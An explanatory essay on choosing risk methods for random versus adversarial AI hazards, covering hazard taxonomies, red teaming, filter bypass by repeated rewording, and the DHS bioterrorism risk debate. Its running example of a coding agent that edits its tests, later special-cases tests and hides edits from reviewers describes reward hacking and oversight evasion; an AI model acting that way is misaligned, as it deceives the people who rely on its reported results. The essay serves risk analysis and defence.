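# Random and adversarial AI hazards: how to choose a risk method

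## What makes a hazard random, and what makes it adversarial?

People who study the harms AI systems cause draw on two older fields. Reliability engineering, which developed around machines such as aircraft and power stations, counts failures to estimate how often they will happen. Security engineering assumes an opponent who looks for a weak point and tries again when the first attempt fails. AI needs both methods. A medical chatbot may occasionally give a patient a wrong dose because of a quirk that nobody was trying to trigger, and someone else may keep rewording a request until the same chatbot explains how to make a poison. Which method fits depends on whether the hazard is random or adversarial, and that is often less obvious than in these two cases.

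Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with an example from communications engineering. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. Noise may corrupt it, so she also sends a checksum, a short number computed from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives and compares the two numbers. If they differ, he knows something was corrupted on the way. A randomly garbled message passes a 32-bit checksum about once in four billion times, which is good enough for most purposes.

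Now suppose Eve wants Bob to read a different message. She intercepts Alice's message, writes her own, and uses the public formula to compute a correct checksum for it, so the forgery passes Bob's check every time. The formula still detects noise as well as before, but its error rate against noise doesn't apply to Eve's forgeries. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, a number that depends on both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have. Without the key, Eve has no practical way to produce the right code for her forgery.

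Even then, she can record a genuine payment order along with its valid code and send both again next week, and Bob will pay twice unless he and Alice numbered their messages. Anderson and Needham describe this kind of problem in *Programming Satan's Computer*. Cryptographic protocols often consist of two to five messages and look easy to get right, yet people routinely find bugs in well-known ones years after publication. They attribute this to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. In his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, Schneier compares their Satan with Murphy, of Murphy's law. He says that a reliable program has to survive random errors, while a secure one has to survive someone who repeatedly makes things fail at the worst possible moment.

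### The test

A hazard is adversarial if the chance of failure changes because something selects for getting past the safeguard. Otherwise, it is stochastic. A safeguard is any barrier, filter, monitor or procedure meant to prevent or limit a harm, such as Alice's checksum. Noise is a stochastic hazard because it gets past the checksum at a rate that depends on the line and the formula, and publishing the formula wouldn't change that rate. An adversarial hazard, such as Eve, takes a route that depends on the safeguards in its way, so its chance of success depends on what the defender does.

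Hazards are random or adversarial by degree. Adversarial pressure is how strongly something selects inputs or actions for their ability to get past a safeguard, whether or not anyone intends it. A teenager who types three rude prompts into a chatbot applies a little, while an intelligence service with a year to work applies a great deal.

The word "because" matters in the question, since failure rates also change for reasons unrelated to getting past a safeguard. A company may test a content filter on English text and then use it on Portuguese, where it misses more. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing. Shift can do as much damage as an attack, but the company can measure the filter again on Portuguese, and the new figure holds until the users change again. Eve, in contrast, tries to work around each repair that Alice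 makes.

Norbert Wiener drew this distinction in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he asked which of two devils a scientist faces when struggling against disorder. The Augustinian devil, named after Augustine, who saw evil as an absence of good, is only the measure of our own weakness. It may take all our resources to uncover, but it doesn't then change its policy to confound us. The Manichaean devil is a real opponent, who keeps his policy secret and changes it as soon as we begin to discover it. Wiener thought nature was Augustinian, so a physicist can take years over an experiment without fear that nature will learn his methods. A physicist's best moments therefore govern his work, while a chess player is limited by his worst moments, because an alert adversary will punish a single mistake. Much the same goes for safeguards, whose average performance over many trials is informative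 when the hazard is random, but whose weakest point matters most against an adversary.

### What each method estimates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example of both. The hazard is a language model (an AI model trained on large amounts of text) whose output carries biases that harm some groups more than others. To state the risk, an assessor adds a severity, "critical", and a likelihood, between one in a thousand and one in ten.

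Random and adversarial hazards differ in how analysts can estimate their likelihood. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates risk by listing the sequences of events that could end in harm and giving each a probability and a consequence. Analysts often draw these sequences as a fault tree, with the harm at the top and the smaller failures that could cause it branching below. An AND joins failures that must happen together, and an OR joins failures that could each be enough alone. If the failures are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities at an AND and, when the probabilities are small, roughly add them at an OR.

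All of this needs numbers at the bottom of the tree. Khlaaf notes that hardware engineers have them, because they have measured how often parts fail and can state a mean time between failures. Applying that number to future parts assumes exchangeability, which means that tested and future cases are alike enough for the first to estimate the second. Ten thousand valves from one factory line, all in ordinary service, come close to satisfying this assumption. A filter's score on ten thousand test prompts satisfies it for users who write the same kinds of prompts in the same proportions. The assumption can fail by accident, through distribution shift, or by design, when Eve picks cases that the test missed.

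Security work therefore starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack a system and with what aims, knowledge and resources. Alice's threat model might describe a thief who can read and alter anything on the line but doesn't have the key. A threat model usually contains no probabilities. It is used to decide what the safeguard has to withstand, and its weakness is that it leaves out any attacker nobody thought of.

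The usual way to check a system against such attackers is red teaming, in which people deliberately search for its weaknesses. For a language model, this often means jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get around the safeguards and draw out harmful content. Khlaaf objects to the name, which comes from cybersecurity, where a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI the term has come to mean probing a model for bad outputs, which she would rather call boundary testing or stress testing. Her objection has some force, since a list of bad outputs gives little indication of whether anyone would notice an attack under way.

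*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of tests. Benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already thought of, and a new capability may bring harms that nobody has written a test for. A benchmark measures how often a model fails on its particular mix of questions. A successful red-team attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it. If a red team finds no failures, that result depends on its budget as well as on the system.

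### Four sources of failure

Chance is the simplest source of hazards. Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, mentions earthquakes, thunderstorms and stray alpha particles that strike computer chips, which are natural events whose rates people don't control. He contrasts them with attacks, which involve incentives. A thunderstorm has no incentive to hit a data centre, and a damaging strike doesn't make another more likely. Most language models also involve chance because they generate text by drawing each next piece of a word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer another.

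A fixed defect stays in one place in the system and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, a programming mistake in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same piece of memory at the same time. Engineers in functional safety, which deals with systems whose failure could injure people, classify such defects as systematic failures rather than random hardware failures. A fixed defect can look random from outside because the conditions that trigger it occur irregularly.

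Whether a fixed defect is a random or an adversarial hazard depends on who supplies the inputs. Bengio and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system presents as fact. Suppose that a coding assistant tends to recommend a software library that doesn't exist, under the same made-up name each time. For ordinary programmers, this is a nuisance that occurs at a more or less stable rate. They try to install the library, get an error and move on. If someone then notices the name and publishes malicious code under it, the same model still produces the name at the same rate, but each mistake does more harm and finding other names like it becomes more valuable.

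Selection without intent is the source people most easily overlook. Wiener explains it using Darwin's theory, in which living things vary, the badly adapted ones die out, and what remains looks purposeful although nobody planned it. He finds the same pattern in the work of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who considered a haphazardly built machine. Its stable arrangements last and its unstable ones vanish, so the machine eventually seems to aim at stability. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic are a familiar example of selection acting against a safeguard. No bacterium is trying to defeat the drug, but those that happen to resist it multiply, so the cure rate in the first year of use is a poor guide to the cure rate in the tenth.

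Training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well on some measure, and search procedures keep the best-scoring of many candidates. Both exert optimization pressure, which favours outputs that wrongly score well along with those that deserve to. If the measure includes a safeguard's result, harmful outputs that the safeguard wrongly passes score as highly as harmless ones.

The last source is agents with aims, which the word "adversary" brings to mind. Eve is an example, and so is a misuser, a person who deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Some AI systems may also belong here because they react to the safeguards around them. The definition leaves this open, and we need evidence about those systems to decide.

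### Intent, consistency and responsiveness

Lin and colleagues classify hazards by intent, assigning unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security. Other published schemes use different criteria. Khlaaf's, for example, separates harm the system does to its surroundings from harm the surroundings do to the system. Intent is the wrong property for choosing a risk method, or at least an incomplete one, because intent and a response to the safeguard can each occur without the other. It is still a sensible basis for dividing up research fields, and it matters a good deal in court.

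A fraudster who sends one scam email to a million addresses and never revises it is malicious, but the share of copies that spam filters stop is stable. An email provider could estimate it from a sample, the way a factory estimates its rate of faulty valves. The bacteria have no malice, yet the drug's failure rate against them climbs because the drug is used. The test therefore classes the fraudster's email as random, like the noise, and the bacteria as adversarial, like Eve, because the estimate for the email should still be right next year, while the estimate for the drug will probably be too low.

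The fraudster might start revising his approach if his income drops. So it is still useful to know about intent, because a hazard with intent behind it may begin to respond even if it doesn't today.

Whether a hazard is random or adversarial is also separate from whether its failures are consistent, meaning that the same input causes them every time. The race condition may show up once a month and a plain arithmetic bug on every run, but neither responds to anything. Eve's forgery is adversarial, and it also works on every run. Erratic behaviour doesn't prove that a hazard is stochastic either, since an opponent may be unpredictable on purpose. Wiener's Manichaean devil plays poker and bluffs, partly so that the other side can never be certain that a bet is honest, a point Wiener takes from the mathematician John von Neumann. Scattered, irregular failures in a log could come from worn-out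 hardware or from a careful attacker, and statistics on the irregularity alone can't distinguish the two.

### Two filters and three hundred tries

The same safeguards can work very differently against random and adversarial hazards. Suppose a company puts two filters around a language model, one on the requests and one on the answers, and each stops 90% of the faults that reach it. A fault causes harm only if both filters miss it. If the misses are independent, the fault tree gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 1% of faults get through.

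Independence matters a lot here. Bengio and colleagues include it in their definition of defence-in-depth, which means layering independent safeguards so that if one fails, others remain. If the company trained both filters on the same examples, they may miss the same things. In the worst case, the second filter catches nothing the first one missed, and 10% pass. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for one shared reason, and it can happen without an adversary.

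If we assume that tries are independent, and a misuser makes 300 varied tries that each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The misuser therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. On average, the first success takes 100 tries.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filters, a misuser who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same is true of 300 accidental faults. After the first success, the next accidental fault still has a 1% chance, so about ten of the next thousand will pass. But the misuser now knows which attempt worked and can repeat it. If the filters return the same result for the same input, nearly all of the next thousand attempts will pass, until somebody at the company notices and closes the route. For some harms, the misuser needs only one set of working instructions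 and has no reason to repeat the attempt.

The figure of 300 tries assumes blind guessing, so it may overstate how many a misuser needs. If misusers can tell which filter blocked a request, they may be able to find wording that passes the first filter in ten tries on average, then keep it and vary the rest until the request passes the second, in another ten. That would take about 20 tries on average instead of 100. It works only if the two parts of the wording don't interfere with each other, which they often might.

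In other respects the figure overstates the misuser's chances. The tries have to differ, because 300 copies of one prompt amount to a single try if the filters are deterministic. The misuser also needs to see each result and stay on the system long enough to make all the tries. If the company closes an account after five blocked requests, the misuser has a chance of just under 5% per account and has to keep opening new ones. The 1% is still correct for accidental faults, but it no longer describes the risk from this person, which depends on how many tries each new account allows, what the misuser can learn from a refusal, and how quickly the company finds and blocks a method that works.

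## How have AI hazards been classified by cause and intent?

An assessor has to know whether a hazard is random or adversarial before relying on a failure rate. Engineers and AI researchers have published many schemes for sorting hazards, mostly for other purposes, such as organising research or deciding who is to blame. Some schemes sort hazards by whether anyone meant harm, some by who or what acted, and some by whether the system broke down or worked too well. A scheme helps an assessor choose a risk method only if its classes need different ways of estimating likelihood.

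Three cases help to compare the schemes. In the first, a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it supplies a court decision that doesn't exist, with a plausible case number. In the second, a fraudster asks the same chatbot for a message posing as a bank. It refuses, so he rewords the request as "training material for bank staff" until it writes the message. In the third, a software company trains a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, and rewards it for every test its code passes. The agent learns to edit the tests so that its code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the score's designers didn't want.

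### Faults and threat sources

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues brought together the vocabularies of reliability and security. They define a failure as a departure from correct service, and a fault as its presumed cause. They describe faults from eight viewpoints with two values each, such as hardware or software, and inside or outside the system. This allows 256 combinations, but they consider only 31 likely. Many of the others make no sense, such as those that would give a cosmic ray an objective.

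One of the eight viewpoints separates malicious faults, which someone introduces to cause harm, from non-malicious ones. Avižienis and colleagues then divide non-malicious human faults into mistakes, which are actions the person didn't intend and isn't aware of, and bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. An operator who knowingly skips a procedure, without realising what damage could follow, has acted deliberately but without malice. Several later AI schemes use the single word "intent" for both deliberateness and malice, which causes problems with the coding agent.

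They also separate accidents from incompetence, where a person or organisation lacked the skill for the job. Their example is a failed replacement for the US air traffic control system, which wasted $1.5 billion. They expect that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether a fault was due to incompetence. Such a finding matters for liability but gives an assessor little help in estimating how often faults will occur.

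The same harm can also involve both malicious and non-malicious faults. When an attacker runs an exploit, a script that takes advantage of a software flaw, the attack is malicious but the flaw is usually an honest mistake. The fraudster's success likewise depended on both his rewording and an unintentional blind spot in the chatbot's safeguards. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion attempt to a physical disturbance that gets through where shielding is missing, since both need an existing weakness. But an intruder, unlike radiation, may look for another weakness after an engineer repairs the first.

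Avižienis and colleagues didn't assign a risk method to each class. They thought the field had yet to agree on how to measure dependability and security. An assessor who has placed a fault in one of the 31 classes therefore still has to choose a method.

The class of a hazard at least partly determines the risk method in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for information system security. NIST recognises four types of threat source. Adversarial sources are people, groups or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers. Accidental sources are staff who make errors in their everyday work. Structural sources are equipment or software that fails through ageing or conditions beyond its expected limits. Environmental sources are disasters and outages outside the organisation's control.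 NIST includes bombing among these, alongside earthquakes and hurricanes, so even here a deliberate act can fall into a non-adversarial class.

To estimate how likely an adversarial event is, assessors typically judge the adversary's capability, intent and targeting (how specifically the adversary has singled out the organisation). For non-adversarial events, they use historical evidence, empirical data or other factors. Both likelihood scales run from "very low" to "very high", but only the non-adversarial scale includes frequencies. An accident or act of nature rates "moderate" if it happens between one and ten times a year, and "very low" if it happens less than once in ten years. An attack rates "moderate" if the adversary is "somewhat likely" to start it.

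Adversaries may respond to the safeguards they perceive by waiting, choosing a softer target, adding resources or changing their method. NIST calls this threat shifting, and it makes past counts unreliable. The concept is very close to the test of whether a hazard responds to safeguards. NIST also mentions fault trees for analysing non-adversarial threats and attack trees for adversarial ones. An attack tree looks much like a fault tree, but its branches are the options open to an attacker.

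Assessors then combine either estimate with a rating of how likely the event is to do harm, using the same NIST table for both. An attack that is moderately likely to start and highly likely to do harm is rated "moderate" overall, as is a flood with the same two ratings. NIST warns in a footnote that these likelihoods are scores that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, not statistical likelihoods. Even so, the flood's rating may be based on a count of past floods and the attack's on someone's opinion, and a manager who sees only the final ranking can't tell that the evidence differs.

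In *Failure Modes in ML*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) rejects putting a single probability on security risk. He argues that security risk is not stochastic and that nobody can hope to measure a well-defined probability for it. He would instead describe an attack as a progression through five stages. Since the defender may not know which stage the attacker has reached, a statement of risk would list the possible stages and give, for each, the probability that the attacker is already at the next one.

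Ladkin's claim is too broad because it includes attacks that stay the same, such as a mass scam email that its sender never revises. It fits the fraudster better, since each refusal changes what he tries next. But Ladkin's proposal still needs a probability for every stage, and he suggests that these may be only qualitative. The proposal would help by making gaps in an assessor's knowledge easier to see, but the assessor would still need evidence about the attacker.

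### Intent in the AI schemes

Most schemes written for machine learning kept intent as the main dividing line. An early example is *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2019 and Microsoft published. They call a failure intentional when an active adversary is trying to subvert the system, and unintentional when the system produces a formally correct but unsafe result without any attacker. They class reward hacking as unintentional. The scheme is older than today's chatbots and mostly covers technical attacks, such as tampering with training data, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

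In the same year, Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both labels focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or the system behaves in unintended ways, and leave out the competition and incentives that made that step likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added structure as a further source of risk.

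On 6 May 2010, one very large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. US share prices fell and rebounded within half an hour, and almost $1 trillion of market value temporarily disappeared. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, where harm builds up as many AI systems become part of society and interact. A crash like this needs neither an attacker nor a broken program, so a threat model would have had no attacker to identify, and failure rates for each algorithm would have given little warning.

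The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include hazards as different as unreliable output, such as the invented citation, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. A company can estimate how often its chatbot invents citations by checking a sample of answers, but it would learn much less by sampling the output of a system that behaves well only when someone is checking.

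In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, while in a mistake, it doesn't know that its output will cause harm. They chose these groups because the remedies differ. The defender faces a hostile user in misuse, but has to treat the AI system itself as an adversary in misalignment. Ordinary testing and safety engineering can help much more with mistakes.

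Of the AI schemes, this one comes closest to what NIST did for computer security. It is also hard to apply, because assessors have to find out what an AI system knew. A coding agent may write "I'll change the test so that it passes" in its working notes, which is fairly good evidence that it knew what it was doing to the test. It is harder to tell whether the agent also knew that the company would object. If an agent writes no notes, assessors have even less evidence.

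Slattery and colleagues (2024) compiled the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks. For each risk, they recorded whether a human or an AI causes it, whether that entity does so intentionally, and whether the risk arises before or after the system is deployed. They count harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. An assessor can therefore record intentional harm by an AI, which wouldn't be possible if only humans could have intentions. These categories don't determine how to estimate likelihood, since a hardware fault and a patient attacker can both cause harm after deployment.

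### Competence and other dimensions

Hazards can also be classified by what the system managed to do, regardless of intent. Chin takes this idea from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes competence-based from incompetence-based hazards. A hazard is competence-based if the model succeeds at something people don't want, and incompetence-based if it fails at something they do want. The invented citation is incompetence-based. The fraudster's message is competence-based because the problem is that the chatbot writes it well. The agent's test editing is also competence-based, since it takes some skill.

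This groups the agent with the fraudster, whereas most schemes based on intent group it with the citation. That is an improvement, but competence and adversarial pressure can still occur separately. A chatbot with no safeguards that writes a scam for anyone who asks is competent in this sense, but nobody has to search for a way to make it comply. A coding assistant that invents a software library is incompetent, but an attacker can still exploit the invented name.

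Chin classifies risks along seven dimensions, including intent and competence, and lists measures for each value. For intentional risks, these include verifying customers' identities, detecting and disrupting malicious use, and strengthening model security. For unintentional risks, Chin lists only better accountability and analysis of what caused past incidents. These measures are sensible, but they mostly reduce harm or assign responsibility for it, and Chin's scheme doesn't estimate probabilities.

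Chin bases the choice of analysis method on a different dimension, whether harm follows a linear path or comes from feedback and interactions. Chin recommends traditional risk management techniques for linear risks and, for non-linear ones, methods that include Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system. This seems right for the stock market crash. But Chin also classes cyberattacks and the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as linear, so an assessor who went by this dimension alone would use traditional techniques for risks from opponents who adapt. Although the path from a request to a weapon may be quite direct, the chance of getting past each safeguard can still change whenever the defender changes something.

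Chin's entry for sudden loss of control, in which a single very capable AI system takes over, is more helpful. Chin lists the intent as "variable" because the system only has to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe, whether or not it intends that outcome.

### The three cases compared

These schemes don't list these exact cases, so most of the entries below are inferences from the schemes' definitions. The last column shows how an assessor would estimate likelihood.

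| Scheme | Sorts by | Invented citation | Fraudster's request | Agent that edits its tests | Does the class change the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Objective, plus seven other viewpoints | Non-malicious | Malicious | Non-malicious | No |
| NIST | Type of threat source | Structural or accidental | Adversarial | Structural | Yes |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Presence of an attacker | Unintentional | Intentional | Unintentional | No |
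| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, misuse or structure | Accident | Misuse | Accident | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | Broad source of risk | Malfunction | Malicious use | Malfunction | No |
| Shah and colleagues | Who or what knowingly causes harm | Mistake | Misuse | Misalignment or mistake | Partly |
| Slattery and colleagues | Entity, intent and timing | AI, unintentional | Human, intentional | AI, intent disputed | No |
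| Wisakanto and colleagues | Competence | Incompetence | Competence | Competence | Partly |
| Chin | Intent, plus six other dimensions | Unintentional | Intentional | Unclear | Through linearity only |

The invented citation and the fraudster cause little disagreement. Under NIST's scheme, the citation is structural if the assessor looks at the chatbot and accidental if the assessor looks at the lawyer who filed it without checking, but the assessor can base the estimate on records in both cases.

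Three assessors, each using a different scheme, could agree on everything the coding agent did and still classify its failure differently. Siva Kumar and colleagues would call the failure unintentional, because nobody at the company wanted the agent to edit the tests. Under Slattery and colleagues' definition, an assessor could argue that the failure was intentional, because the edited tests were an expected outcome of the agent's pursuit of a high score. Shah and colleagues' classification would depend on what the agent knew.

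NIST's scheme shows how putting a hazard in the wrong class can lead to a bad estimate. NIST defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. (Avižienis and colleagues also count other systems, such as malicious software, as intruders.) Under NIST's scheme, the agent therefore falls into the structural class, where the assessor relies on past data. Suppose the agent edited its tests 40 times last year, according to the logs. That rates as "high" on NIST's scale, which covers 10 to 100 times a year. The company then makes the test files read-only, the edits stop, and the assessor changes the rating to "very low".

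If the company then keeps training with the same score, the agent may learn to write code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. The logs contain no examples of this. "Very low" is still correct for how often the agent edits test files, but the company wanted to know how often it would cheat in any way.

The adversarial half of NIST's scheme doesn't fit much better. The assessor could rate the agent's capability, since it is evidently good at programming. But NIST rates intent by how far an adversary wants to steal from an organisation or damage its work, and the agent may have no such aim. Targeting describes how an adversary selects a victim, and the agent never selected one. NIST's concept of threat shifting does fit, because the agent changed its method after the company blocked the old one.

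In this case, the assessor therefore needs to ask whether anything is still selecting for ways around the fix before asking about intent. If the company has stopped training and the agent's tasks stay much the same, a measured rate of test editing may be a good estimate, whatever the agent intended. If training continues, the company also needs people to look for the next loophole.

Wisakanto and colleagues treat reward hacking in both of these ways. They class the predictable exploitation of a clearly defined reward as a "known known", a risk that assessors understand and can measure. Elsewhere, they argue that calculating the mean time between failures is insufficient for modern AI, because a system may find ways to satisfy its objective that its designers never anticipated. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns a loophole that somebody has already found, while the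 second concerns loopholes that nobody has found yet.

What the agent knew can still be useful evidence. Suppose two agents edit their tests, using the same loophole to get the same score, but one does it openly and the other hides the edits from its code reviewers. The company should worry more about the second agent, because it has already adjusted to one safeguard and may well adjust to the next.

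## Why can probabilistic risk assessment mislead when an opponent adapts?

An assessor who expects an opponent to look for new loopholes still has to decide which safeguards to pay for first. Probabilistic risk assessment gives an apparently simple answer, which is to put a number on each risk and spend money where it brings the numbers down most. Terrorism risk analysts in the United States argued for several years about whether this works when the opponent chooses where to strike. They argued mainly about one formula:

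risk = P(attack) × P(success given attack) × consequence

Suppose a port has a 2% chance of being attacked this year, an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 10 expected deaths this year. The same formula works for floods, using the chance of a high river, the chance that the water breaks through the dyke, and the resulting deaths. But a fence around the port may send the attackers to a railway station instead, which NIST calls threat shifting.

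### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which a presidential directive required it to repeat every two years. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. Analysts ranked 28 biological agents, 27 of them natural pathogens and one an engineered, drug-resistant form of anthrax. They used an event tree, a diagram that branches forward from a terrorist's decision to attack through the possible sequences of events. Dozens of experts on biological weapons judged the probability of each branch, such as the terrorist choosing a particular pathogen or managing to acquire it. Computer models then estimated the consequences.

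DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method, and Parnell and his co-authors all sat on the review committee. The committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), identified problems ranging from statistical mistakes to models far more detailed than the available data. It also questioned how DHS had modelled terrorists, with experts assigning probabilities to their decisions much as they would to an earthquake or a reactor fault. In a draft of the report, the committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

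To follow this advice, analysts would describe what the terrorists want, what they can do and which defences they can see, and then calculate which attack would serve them best. If DHS stockpiled a vaccine against one pathogen, the analysts would repeat the calculation and might find that the terrorists now preferred another. A model with fixed attack probabilities would include the benefit of the vaccine but not the terrorists' change of pathogen.

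The probabilities in a risk assessment may stop being right once DHS acts on them and terrorists see what it has done. This is a better objection than the one Parnell and colleagues make when they apply the method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center being the target and another to planes being the weapons, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But small probabilities do no harm if they are right. Any attack is improbable if you describe it in enough detail, and so is any particular flood, which is why analysts add up the risks of all the scenarios on the tree.

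In its reply to the draft, DHS (2008) said that the committee had misunderstood the assessment. According to DHS, intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the probabilities already accounted for an intelligent adversary. DHS added that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had defended this idea at a meeting, and that a simpler analysis run alongside the event tree had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities.

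DHS also objected to the committee's proposed models, in which terrorists always choose the attack that does the most damage. A biological attack has many complicated steps, and even the US government couldn't always predict the consequences after a decade of modelling. An analyst would need to know how much damage the terrorists expected to do, and DHS said that data on this didn't exist.

This last objection seems right. A model of a perfectly informed terrorist could lead DHS to spend heavily on defences against attacks that no real group would think of. But the rest of the reply shows only that the probabilities may have been reasonable when the experts gave them. DHS wanted the assessment to guide spending on biodefence, so it needed to know how each purchase would change the probabilities. Two analyses can both miss that change even if they agree on today's priorities.

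Ezell and colleagues, two of whom had written a technical note supporting DHS's reply, defended PRA for terrorism in *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They argued that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, for terrorism as much as for natural hazards or engineered systems. An analyst who gives an attack a 30% chance is describing her own uncertainty and doesn't have to believe that terrorists act at random. This is a good answer to Ladkin's complaint that security risk has no well-defined probability. However, a probability that accurately describes the defender's uncertainty can still be a poor basis for deciding what to defend.

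### An attacker who can check first

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered Ezell and colleagues with an example in which the defender correctly estimates each attack's chance of success. An attacker can carry out one of two attacks, and both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or split it between the two, which reduces the deaths at either target to 200,000.

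An attacker who wants the best chance of success will choose B. A standard PRA therefore gives B an attack probability of 100% and recommends spending everything on B. This leaves 60,000 expected deaths (60% of 100,000), compared with 120,000 for a split defence.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, but can't do the same for A. There is a 60% chance that he learns B will work and goes ahead with it. There is a 40% chance that he learns B will fail, so he tries A instead, which succeeds 30% of the time. If the defender has spent everything on B, this saves 900,000 lives when the attacker chooses B and none when he chooses A:

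0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives saved

A split defence saves 800,000 lives whichever attack succeeds:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 expected lives saved

Splitting the budget therefore saves 36,000 more lives, even though the 30% and 60% figures were correct. The PRA's value for P(attack) was wrong because it was based on the assumption that the attacker would decide using only what the defender knew.

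The attacker in this example doesn't respond to the defences because he cares only about whether his attack succeeds, and the defences only reduce the number of deaths. Suppose instead that he wants to kill as many people as possible and can see where the money went. If the defender has spent everything on B, even a successful attack there kills only 100,000 people, while an attack on A kills 300,000 on average, so he always chooses A. Expected deaths rise from 180,000 to 300,000. If the defender splits the money, the attacker's choices and the 144,000 expected deaths stay the same.

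The attacker's research matters only if it could change which target he chooses. Brown and Cox also describe much less informative research, which would move the chance of a successful attack only to 40% or 80% for B and to 25% or 35% for A. B is still the better target in every case, so the PRA's advice to defend B is correct.

A defender often won't know what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the defender does know (the "uncertainty set"). The defender then chooses the option with the least bad worst case, a method called robust optimisation. The table shows the expected deaths in three cases, calculated from their assumptions. In the last column, the attacker can research both attacks, prefers A if both will work, and does not attack if neither will.

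| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker learns whether B will work | Attacker learns whether each will work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the budget gives the lowest worst-case death toll, at 144,000, but results in 60,000 more deaths if the attacker learns nothing. If we consider only the first two cases, splitting gives fewer expected deaths only when the chance that the attacker can research B is above 62.5%. A defender with good intelligence about the attacker might reasonably spend everything on B.

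When the attacker can research both attacks, he sometimes decides that neither is worth trying, so the chance of an attack falls to 72%. But without any defence, every attack he makes succeeds, so he succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% for an uninformed attacker. Brown and Cox's claim that the defender's risk is lowest in this case is therefore true of the chance of an attack, but not of expected deaths.

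### Estimates that attackers can use

An estimate can also change the attacker's behaviour if he finds out about it. Brown and Cox imagine experts ranking five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to succeed, so he carries out the third. The ranking is self-defeating, because the attacks the experts ranked as most likely now have no chance of happening.

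Another attacker may be unsure which attack would work and try the one that the defender's PRA ranks as most likely to succeed. This makes the ranking self-fulfilling, so it would have predicted his choice just as well if the experts had ranked the attacks at random.

The experts could have given both attackers the same ranking, based on the same evidence. Keeping the PRA secret would help, although attackers may be able to guess much of it from where the defender posts guards. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem with the two targets, because the attacker in that case never needed to see the PRA.

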